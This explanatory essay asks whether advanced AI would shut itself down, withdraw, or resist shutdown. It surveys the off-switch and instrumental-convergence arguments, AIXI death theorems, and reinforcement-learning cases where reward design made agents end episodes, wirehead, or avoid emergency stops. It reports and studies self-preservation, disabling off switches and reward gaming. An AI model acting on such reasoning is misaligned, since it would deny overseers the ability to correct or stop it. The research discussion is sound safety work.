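# Self-termination and withdrawal as outcomes for advanced AI: what makes them likely or unlikely

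## What it means for an AI to end itself or withdraw

Self-termination occurs when an AI system chooses to end its own operation, either by stopping itself or by getting people to stop it. Withdrawal is a milder outcome, in which the system keeps running but no longer pursues anything that affects the world much. Some people expect that a sufficiently capable machine would lose interest in its task, or find an easier way to satisfy its goal, and so end itself or withdraw before it could do damage.

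Most of the technical literature predicts that advanced AI will tend to keep itself running, since almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to do so. On this view, designers will have to work hard to build a machine that people can switch off. The idea has reached a wide public. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", and then asks whether a machine can want anything.

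### An agent and its off switch

Suppose someone builds a machine to fetch coffee. The machine is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system in much the same way and leaves open whether neural networks or theorem provers do the choosing. Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand for this pattern of choice and imply nothing about feelings.

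Designers can specify the machine's goal as a utility function or as a reward. A utility function scores whole outcomes, for example 1 if the cup reaches the desk and 0 if it does not. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and training or design makes the agent maximise the total over time. The coffee machine might receive 1 at the step when the cup arrives and 0 at every other step. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a cup ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now; with 0.99, it counts for about 0.90, because a higher factor reduces the value of delayed rewards less. Coffee on the desk is the final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. Instrumental goals, such as finding the kitchen and keeping the battery charged, matter only as means to it.

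The off state is a state in which the agent takes no more actions and which it cannot leave by itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines it mathematically in two ways. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Under the first definition, death occurs when the environment returns nothing, so the agent's rule for choosing actions has no input and no action follows. Under the second, the agent falls into a trap where it receives the same observation and reward forever, whatever it does. Martin et al. prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves identically under both definitions, provided that the trap gives a reward of zero. Both definitions require only that the agent's choices no longer make any difference, and neither mentions power supplies, erased memory or experience.

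### Four outcomes that share a name

"Shutting itself down" or "giving up", said of an AI, may mean any of four things, which differ in what is still running afterwards and who could undo it.

If the coffee machine ends its own process, it cannot restart itself, but its program is still on a disk, and whoever holds the disk can start it again. A real machine's off state can therefore be reversed from outside, unlike the mathematical trap, which has no exit. Anything the machine started beforehand also keeps running. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worries that an AI might release other powerful systems before shutting down, to make sure that its own shutdown works.

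An AI that cannot shut itself down could get people to do it by asking, bargaining, or causing so much trouble that its owner turns it off. Conitzer describes a benign version, in which the operators promise to shut the AI down as a reward for doing a reasonable job at some other task. This is still self-termination, since the agent chose it, and it ends in the same off state. Until somebody acts, though, the whole agent is still running and directing its abilities at the people around it, who decide whether it stops and whether it starts again.

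A machine can also keep running but give itself a trivial goal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function amounts to "make this register as big as possible", it can increment the register without playing chess. The coffee machine could likewise increase its count of cups delivered without delivering any. This is wireheading, in which an agent obtains reward by controlling the signal or its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. The machine keeps the planning ability that found the shortcut. It also has the same reason to stay on as a machine whose goal is to deliver coffee, because it can't increment anything while it is off. People can rewrite it or switch it off only if it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

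An AI may also simply refuse a task or abandon it partway through. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry imagines an intelligence with no overarching ends, "something that simply sits there, understanding without striving". An AI that withdraws in this way is still running and can resume work at any moment without anyone's help. It is also hard to tell from idleness alone why an AI has stopped. One that has withdrawn because it lost its goal looks the same to an observer as one that has not withdrawn and is waiting for its owner to leave.

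### The case for expecting an AI to stay on

The best-known argument that an AI will resist shutdown by default uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) claims that unless designers take special precautions, such a robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and will also try to copy itself onto other machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is first on his list. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive so that it can help bring the goal about, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom therefore dislikes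 Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

The argument's defenders acknowledge that it has limits. Bostrom allows that, because software can copy itself, the survival of one instance may matter little as long as something with the same goal carries on. A coffee machine could stop without any loss to its goal if an identical machine were ready to take over. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* rests self-preservation on the premise that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. That premise fails if a better machine with the same goal is available, and the agent may then even have a reason to make way for it. A blog post from the research group AI Impacts notes that survival is important to an AI with long-term goals, but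 that it is not obvious an advanced AI would have any.

The coffee machine example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his 2016 *Scientific American* article "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?", he writes that a machine would wish to preserve itself because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or put there by people. One of his lecture slides gives the argument in three lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch.

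The last step of the argument also requires that somebody is likely enough to use the off switch, and that disabling it would lose the agent less than it saves. Russell supplied these assumptions in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, so attacking would hardly ever be its best plan. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he defined it.

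I think both men have a point. The model shows that a machine with no survival instinct can still resist shutdown, but it leaves out the downsides of resisting, which determine how often this would happen. If pressing the button has any downside, even a single step of delay with a discount factor below 1, a small enough risk of shutdown no longer justifies pressing it. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. Theorems about the share of goals that favour survival are attempts to answer this kind of question.

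### LeCun's objection, and what it would establish

Yann LeCun has long held that machines will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. Brown, in *When the Singularity Comes, Will A.I. Fear Death?*, reports a talk at New York University in which LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called drives "orthogonal to intelligence", meaning that a system with any level of intelligence can have drives of any strength. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence and the survival instinct occur together in animals because animals evolved intelligence to help them survive and reproduce. AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve the instinct.

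This doesn't refute Russell's argument, because it never relied on an instinct. LeCun addresses that argument more directly in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He said that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. He added that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. Boudry's essay for Human Progress goes further, arguing that designers should make every goal conditional and time-bounded, to be pursued only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions. He observes that no chess engine resists a reboot just before it delivers mate.

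That observation is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because an ordinary chess engine has no representation of its own off switch. The encyclopedia entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* explicitly limits Russell's argument to agents that understand how their being off relates to the coffee not arriving. Omohundro's robot meets this condition, unlike Boudry's engine. The proposal about time-bounded goals is the stronger part of the case, since a machine whose goal expires loses its reason to stay on.

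Even if LeCun is right that machines have no wish to survive, they would not necessarily wish to stop. Once a machine told to fetch coffee has delivered it, running and being off score the same, so the machine will neither protect its off switch nor press it. Until then, it has a reason to stay on whether or not it cares about itself. *The Off-Switch Game*, a formal study of when a robot would let a human turn it off, makes the same point about a robot that is otherwise completely indifferent between life and death.

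*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026), a preprint, makes the distinction exact. It compares two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running. The agent is indifferent to its own existence if the difference in utility between the two states equals the difference in how far its goal is achieved, with nothing added for being alive. Suppose the coffee machine has a 90% chance of delivering the cup if it is running and no chance if it is off. Running is then worth 0.9 more to it, entirely because of the coffee. The machine satisfies the definition but will still avoid the off switch, so Mao adds a separate constraint that bars the system from counting its own existence in any means-end reasoning.

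A shutdown-averse agent works to stay on, a shutdown-seeking agent works to bring about its own shutdown, and a shutdown-neutral agent spends no effort on either. LeCun's argument supports neutrality at most. Corrigibility concerns an agent's conduct towards its operators. A corrigible agent lets them correct it or turn it off without deceiving or obstructing them. Russell's remedy, in Scientific American, aims at corrigibility. Because his robot is unsure what people value, it expects that a human who presses the off switch is probably preventing a mistake. It therefore keeps the switch working and accepts shutdown, but does not seek it.

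### What "default" means

An outcome is the default if it happens when designers neither aim for it nor prevent it. Omohundro has this in mind when he defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". LeCun's safeguards are explicit counteraction, so much of his disagreement with Russell is about what engineers will do rather than about the default. LeCun compared worrying about machines without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would leave the brakes out. He had also mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clickthroughs some years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that capable people do put wrong objectives into powerful systems.

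The distinction matters just as much for self-termination. If capable machines stopped by default, even careless developers would get the benefit, whereas if a machine stops only because somebody gave it that goal, the benefit depends on how well the goal was engineered. Language models don't fit neatly into either case, because training on human writing can instil behaviour that no designer chose. Mao suspects that this training causes most of the resistance seen in shutdown tests on such models.

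### Three things a safety property needs

A machine that is certain to stop may still be dangerous. Boudry, arguing in the Human Progress newsletter that AI has no self-preservation unless people program it, gives the example of a killer drone that has no interest in surviving and is instructed to find its target and blow itself up. Self-termination protects people only if the AI stops before it does harm. Even an AI whose main goal is shutdown might do harm first. Conitzer points out that it could delay shutdown and use the time to make major changes to the world so that its shutdown plan, or the backup plan, was sure to succeed.

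The AI must also stop without causing harm. An AI whose only goal is to be off has no reason to avoid destroying the world to achieve it, so Conitzer would have it stop "gracefully and quickly" and with little influence on anything else. Even a quiet shutdown can do damage. He imagines a powerful AI that fails for a long time to reach its off switch, meanwhile helps people with many things until they depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then works out how to stop.

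An AI that shuts itself down also has to stay off, but other people can restart it. A company whose expensive system keeps switching itself off has a faulty product, and the obvious fix is to turn it back on and make the switch harder to reach. Conitzer thinks a restart could make sense if people first studied what had happened and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. If they simply strengthen the barrier to the switch and try again, he writes, the original failsafe was pointless. He adds that competing developers might do this repeatedly, until the system they are restarting is capable enough to do dangerous things before it reaches the switch.

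## How the value of being off decides whether an agent stops

Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because it values coffee and being off is worth zero to it. Designers usually don't choose this value. It is zero because an agent that stops receives no further rewards. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore stay on if it expects the rest of its run to add up to more than zero, and stop as soon as it can if it expects less than zero.

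### Comparing the rest of the run with zero

Suppose an agent receives the same reward c at every step and could run forever. With discount factor g, its total is c + cg + cg² and so on, or c/(1 − g). With g = 0.9, a reward of 0.1 per step makes continuing worth 1, so the agent stays on. If the reward is −0.1 instead, continuing is worth −1, and the agent turns itself off at the first opportunity.

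Most tasks mix penalties with rewards. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 at each of ten steps and then a reward R, after which nothing more happens. With g = 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.51, while the reward, ten steps away, counts for about 0.349R. Continuing beats stopping only if R exceeds about 18.7. A more patient agent, with g = 0.99, would continue for any R above about 10.6.

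Skill also lowers the threshold. An agent that can do the same job in five steps needs a prize of only about 6.9, so greater ability gives it less reason to stop. This counts against the idea that a machine would give up once it became capable enough. But if every step carries a penalty and no prize ever comes, greater ability only helps the agent reach the off switch sooner. The agent will even work to get there, because it loses 10 if it takes a penalty of 1 per step forever, but only 6.5 if it can reach the switch in ten steps.

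Adding 1 to the reward for every step of the ten-step job leaves the task and the machine unchanged. The ten steps now carry no penalty and the last one gives a reward of R + 1, so the agent continues for any positive prize.

### When adding a constant changes the decision

Engineers often treat a shift like this as harmless, and in many settings it is. If every run lasts exactly N steps whatever the agent does, adding k to each step's reward raises every plan's total by the same k(1 − gᴺ)/(1 − g), so the best plan doesn't change.

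Adding a constant to the reward at each step matters once an agent's actions can change how long the run lasts. The agent receives the constant three times if it stops after three steps and a thousand times if it runs for a thousand, but not while it is off. A positive constant therefore favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

The shift becomes harmless again if designers apply it to the off state too. If being off gives a reward of d per step forever, the agent compares c/(1 − g) with d/(1 − g), and only the difference between c and d matters. In the ten-step example, adding the extra 1 to every step, including those after the agent has stopped, adds 10 to both sides, so the threshold stays at 18.7. If the two sides are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer running or stopping. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't matter either, because it can't turn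 a positive total into a negative one.

### AIXI and the missing probability

Martin and colleagues proved versions of this argument for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates the weights from its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of what a very intelligent agent would do.

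Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no general procedure can exclude them all in advance. AIXI's predictions therefore form a semimeasure, a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. If it assigns probability 0.6 to one possible next observation and 0.3 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that no observation comes and the agent dies at this step.

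This kind of death is equivalent to a trap with reward zero (Theorem 5), because a history that breaks off adds nothing more to the agent's expected total reward, and the trap adds only zeros. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of zero, although its designers never specified that value.

Two further theorems concern a version of AIXI that already knows its true environment. If no reward is negative and at least one available action has some value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative and an action leading to certain, immediate death is available, the agent takes it (Theorem 8). Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to build self-terminating agents.

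Both theorems are about certain death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is only a risk. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a dangerous one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If 1 is subtracted from both rewards, always taking the safe action is worth 0 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 1/3. The agent then takes a 50% risk of ending itself at every step, although the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed.

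AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and Martin and colleagues show that it grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives (Theorem 10). For any risky environment, there is a safe twin that produces the same observations in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each step AIXI survives is evidence for the safe twin. Suppose the true risk is 10% per step and AIXI initially considers both environments equally likely. After it has survived 20 steps, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the safe twin. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI can't learn from that. As it continues to survive, its estimate of the chance of death falls towards zero, whatever the true risk (Theorem 11).

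This confidence covers only the actions that AIXI takes. In an environment with a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. By the same reasoning, if an agent that wants to stop tries an unreliable off switch and is still running afterwards, it will take this as evidence that the switch doesn't work.

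### Other ways to value the missing probability

The theorems depend on interpreting the missing probability as death. Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Wyeth later questioned this interpretation, writing that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a bad predictor, in which case the agent doesn't know what comes next but has no reason to think that nothing does.

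Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine an agent that treats the missing probability as total ignorance and assumes the worst of all the possible ways to fill the gap. The resulting expected value is called a Choquet integral. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst future gives zero reward forever, and the agent values its options exactly as AIXI does under the death interpretation.

On other reward scales, the two interpretations lead to different decisions. In the example with the dangerous action, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst future after a gap gives a reward of 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of the dangerous action above 2/3. The value works out to 4/3, which is more than the 1 for playing safe, so the agent takes the risk. It still takes the risk if both rewards are reduced by 1, because the reward in the worst future falls by the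 same amount. Adding a constant to the rewards never changes this kind of agent's decision. If all rewards are negative, a gap in the predictions still means the worst possible future, so the agent has no reason to seek it. The self-terminating agent of Theorem 8 therefore doesn't appear under this interpretation.

Ignorance may still be the wrong interpretation. An agent that really can be destroyed would be wrong to treat its destruction as a future with low rewards. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They mention normalisation as an alternative, in which the agent scales up its remaining predicted probabilities until they add up to 1 and then acts as if it could not end. They also define a version of AIXI that assigns a utility to every finite history, so its designers must decide what each way of ending is worth.

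### Game players and robots that ended their runs early

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, usually over a series of episodes that each end when time runs out or the agent fails. Researchers ran into the zero-point problem in practice with this kind of training, and much of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2020.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe how rewards can lead an agent to prolong an Atari game or to end it. In Breakout, the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks. An agent that receives +1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies gets a high score, even though the reward contains no information about bricks, because staying alive for a long time also produces points. With negative rewards, they write, the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

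*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect in a simulated pendulum. The controller had to keep costs low, and the episode ended if the pendulum left a permitted region. This rule created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum out of the region to avoid further costs. The paper recommends a penalty for ending the episode or an "alive bonus" for every step before the end, and argues that earlier work did not emphasise the danger enough.

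A penalty for ending the episode keeps the agent going only if it is larger than the discounted loss from continuing. If each step gives a reward of −0.1 and the discount factor g is 0.9, continuing is worth −1, so a penalty of 1 only produces a tie. If g is 0.99, continuing is worth −10, and the agent will end the episode despite the same penalty.

Designers have also deliberately used the zero reward that follows termination. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to copy human movements. An episode ended when a character's torso or head touched the ground, and the character got zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling as long as staying upright brings a positive reward.

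### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Imitation learning made the problem harder to see, because the reward comes from a trained network rather than a person. In a common method called GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward for a step increases with D. The two standard formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive.

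Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that either choice biases the learner, because the software implicitly gives the end of an episode a reward of zero. Their example has three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then to the goal, where the episode ends. With the formula that is never negative, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last, and zero for moving backwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a total reward of about 0.77. A learner that goes back once and repeats the first move before continuing to the goal gets about 1.06, so the reward favours circling near the goal over copying the expert.

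The same bias can make a bad method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues used a frozen, untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step, so the learner received the same positive reward whatever it did. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, this learner reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and did better than a method that copied the expert's moves directly.

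A third formula, from a method called AIRL, can produce positive or negative rewards. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to avoid these rewards by finishing episodes early. The bias towards stopping here depends on the learner's skill, so it can appear without any change to the reward formula.

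Their remedy is to treat "episode over" as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert's episodes end in that state, the agent can learn to imitate ending. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks. With a reward formula that is never negative and no special treatment of the end, the arm failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. With the remedy, it quickly learned to imitate them.

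Later papers accepted this explanation but found limits to the proposed fix. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes two tasks that are identical except that each step gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other. In both, the agent can either keep moving between two states or leave early. An algorithm biased towards stopping does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one, so testing on only one of them could hide the bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that a single learned reward for ending doesn't work well if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the fix also turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around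 each environment.

### Agents that avoid dying out of curiosity

With curiosity-driven agents, by contrast, designers can remove the zero value assigned to being off. Such an agent earns reward for encountering things it predicted badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), an agent playing Super Mario learned to dodge enemies and avoid fatal events without being rewarded for either.

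Burda and colleagues saw that the signal marking the end of an episode could by itself make an agent avoid death. The agent's rewards are its prediction errors, which are never negative, so if rewards stop at death, it has a reason to survive even if the game is uninteresting. They removed the signal and counted expected rewards from the next game as well. Death then became "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if it is boring.

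The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. They were comparing continued play with what actually followed death, not with an artificial value of zero. Their survival therefore depended on how the game happened to restart. If death had led to a new level every time, the same curiosity would have favoured dying.

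The experiments confirm that the arithmetic holds in trained systems as well as in theorems, and that agents find these shortcuts without anyone intending it. They don't show that a trained agent has a view about being switched off. Each training episode is followed by another, and the agent learns only that some positions in a game lead to higher totals than others. A controller that has learned to drop a pendulum will not try to cut its own power.

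### Doing nothing as the best-scoring policy

An agent that can't end its run may still score highest by doing nothing, which is closer to withdrawal than to self-termination. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a reward for an agent that decides when to call a compute-intensive simulator while solving a problem. Each call subtracted 1 from the total, and other choices subtracted nothing. With only these rules, an agent that never called the simulator would have received the maximum total, zero, even if it solved nothing. The designers therefore added a penalty that made every failed run score worse than the worst successful one. With a limit of 50 calls, a successful run scores at least −50, and a failed run scores −51 whether or not the agent called the simulator.

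Lowering the value of ending an episode can have a similar effect. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a legged robot to follow a commanded speed and to avoid the falls and collisions that end an episode. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a robot that learned from scratch tended to halt in front of the obstacle because moving might end the episode. The episode continued, but the robot was no longer doing its task. The designers added a bonus for keeping its speed close to the command.

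### One term in the update rule

In most training code, the value of being off depends on a single term. After each step, the agent updates its estimate of how good its last action was. If the run continues, the new estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the programmer has marked the step as a termination, the code drops the value of the next state and keeps only the reward. The programmer can instead mark the step as a truncation, meaning the run was merely cut short, and the code keeps the value of the next state even though the agent never acted in it.

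In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) took a controller that had partly learned to land a simulated spacecraft and trained it further under a supervisor that triggered an emergency stop when something went wrong. In one experiment, they set the reward for being stopped to zero, which should have left the controller unchanged, but they also marked each stop as a termination. The controller learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

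The stop itself carried no penalty, but the controller lost everything it would have gained afterward. Pronovost and colleagues found that this loss outweighed all the other terms. They recommend marking emergency stops as truncations and, if designers want the agent to avoid them, adding an explicit penalty whose size the designers can control.

This experiment is the closest of these to the shutdown problem, because the controller avoided an emergency stop without being asked to. But it could not disable the stop or deceive the supervisor. It could avoid the stop only by flying in ways that didn't trigger an intervention, which is usually what a supervisor wants. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent with more options would use them to prevent a stop.

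Programmers still make the choice differently from one environment to the next. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains robots with a controller that steps in to help them recover, lists the rewards its test environments give on the final step. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, includes a penalty of 1. The environment for Go1, a four-legged robot, never gives a reward below zero and gives exactly zero on the last step. Ant, another simulated robot, still gets its bonus of 1 for being healthy on the last step, minus that step's penalties. *Light-Loco-Parkour* treats endings differently within one environment. A collision counts against the robot, but walking off the edge of the terrain patch is treated as an interruption and does not.

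### Why language models have no single zero point

Designers of a simulated robot can look up the reward their code gives at the end of an episode. This is harder for language models, which go through several stages of training that don't share a scale. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train frontier systems mainly by next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Next-token prediction scores each prediction against the actual text. The model can't lengthen or shorten that text to improve its score, so it doesn't choose between continuing and stopping at this stage.

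Reinforcement learning then introduces rewards, often for reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. *Improve Reasoning Ability by Reinforcing Only from Positive Rollouts* calls this the dominant approach to improving reasoning and notes that the rewards are typically binary, so an attempt either passes or fails. Its own method learns only from passing attempts, so methods differ in how they treat failure.

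The choice of reward scale could affect whether a model abandons a task. Suppose success scores 1, while failure and giving up both score 0. Trying is never worse than giving up. If failure scores −1 instead and giving up still scores 0, a model that maximises expected reward should give up whenever its chance of success is below one half. Both scales rank success above failure, and a developer might switch between them without thinking about whether the model will give up.

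Giving up on a problem differs from shutdown, though, because the episode ends with the answer and the same model is available for the next problem. The zero reward for a failed answer therefore doesn't measure what the model would gain or lose by being off. To apply Theorem 7 or Theorem 8 to a language model, we would first need to know that it maximises some reward, which reward that is, and what it would receive after shutdown. Researchers can't establish any of these from its training record, so they have to test how the model behaves when it can influence its own shutdown.

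## How many goals would favour stopping

A machine with a different goal from Russell's coffee machine might do better by stopping. To predict what capable agents do by default, researchers would need to know how common each kind of goal is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem on this question: in many environments, most reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state) make it optimal to stay on. The off state is only one of the states an agent could end up in, and an agent that stays on can still reach the others.

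### One off state and nine rooms

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. It can turn itself off, or it can walk to any of nine rooms and stay there forever. Being off is permanent too, so the robot has ten end states to choose from. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for every state independently from one continuous distribution. The robot receives the reward of its current state at every step, including while it is off.

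If the robot is very patient, the few rewards it collects in the corridor hardly matter, and it heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the ten end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning itself off is best 1 time in 10.

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If the off state has the highest reward in an assignment, swapping its reward with that of any room produces an assignment in which the robot should go to that room. There are nine rooms, so each assignment that favours stopping has nine counterparts that favour staying on.

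Turner and colleagues generalise this swap. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each outcome. If the agent can reach at least one other state where it can stay forever, the functions that favour the off state never outnumber those that favour the alternatives, and if it can reach two, they can be outnumbered. In their Pac-Man example, the player dies by going left. "Game over" is a single end state, while the other directions lead to thousands, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

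### What the environment and the agent must be like

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see which state it is in and acts optimally. The agent must also maximise its average reward per step over an endless run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.

An impatient robot, with a discount factor close to 0, looks only one step ahead, so it compares the reward for being off with the reward for the next stretch of corridor. Each is higher half the time, so the chance that stopping is best rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, even though the robot can still reach all nine rooms. Turner and colleagues prove a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the options after one choice to include an exact copy of the options after the other, and they call such symmetries hard to satisfy.

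An action that leaves more options open isn't always the one that is usually best. In one example, one action keeps three end states within reach and another keeps only two. When rewards are random, the second action is still optimal two times in three, because for most reward functions the first is a detour.

The count uses a randomly drawn reward for the off state, but most training code sets that reward to zero. If we also set it to zero and draw the rooms' rewards from a distribution symmetric around zero, stopping is best only when all nine rooms have negative rewards, which happens 1 time in 512.

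### When the draw favours the off state

Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and a designer who wants the robot to stop adds 0.5 to the reward for being off. Stopping is then best about 60% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Turner and colleagues count reassignments without weighting them by likelihood. The bonus could go on any of the ten end states, and if it goes on one of the nine rooms, stopping is best less than 5% of the time. Those nine placements all count, even though a designer who wants the robot to stop is unlikely to choose them.

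Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal, but if people designed and trained the agent, evidence about which goals that process tends to produce has to take precedence over the count.

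### Goals that do favour stopping

An agent can lose more than it gains by running, as when a delivery robot has no orders left but still incurs a small penalty for electricity at every step.

A short deadline has a weaker effect. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would only delay the milk. Protecting the off switch isn't worth the delay either if little time remains. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step until a deadline, disabling the switch takes one step, and there is a 5% chance that someone is about to use it. With ten steps left, the agent expects to lose about 0.5 if it leaves the switch alone, which is less than the 1 it would lose by spending a step to disable it. With a thousand steps left, it expects to lose about 50, so disabling the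 switch is worthwhile. After the deadline, the agent is neutral about shutdown.

An agent would serve some goals better by shutting down. For example, a program told to minimise a building's power consumption might itself be the largest consumer. An agent might also make way for a better machine with the same goal, but it would resist being shut down before the replacement was ready, because stopping is only a means to that goal.

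These goals aren't exotic, and engineers could choose them deliberately. But each gives a reason to stop only because of a particular drawback to continuing or a particular alternative, and greater intelligence doesn't create either.

### Whether a finished task is a reason to stop

LeCun has remarked that a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This suggests a simpler hope, that most tasks end and a capable agent would finish its task and stop.

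This depends on how the designers define success. Suppose the coffee machine maximises the probability that the cup is on the desk. Its camera isn't perfect, so after delivery it is 99% sure. Each further check lets it find and correct half of the remaining errors, which raises the probability to 99.5%, then 99.75%, but never to 100%. Nothing in the goal counts against checking, so the machine always has a reason to continue. It also has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since someone might take the cup away afterwards. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes the same problem in a language model that software has set up to plan towards a goal. Such a model may reason that it can best ensure its task is complete by continuing to run.

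This changes if each check carries a penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to losing a 0.1% chance of success, the machine makes three checks and then stops checking, because a fourth would add only about 0.06%. It still doesn't turn itself off unless standing idle is penalised too.

Designers could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Once its chance of success reaches 99%, turning itself off would satisfy the goal, but so would checking the cup for the next ten years. The goal doesn't favour either plan, so the choice depends on something else, such as the order in which the machine considers them. If it picks at random from ten satisfactory plans and only one ends with the machine off, it will turn itself off 1 time in 10. A plan that includes disabling the off switch may also meet the threshold.

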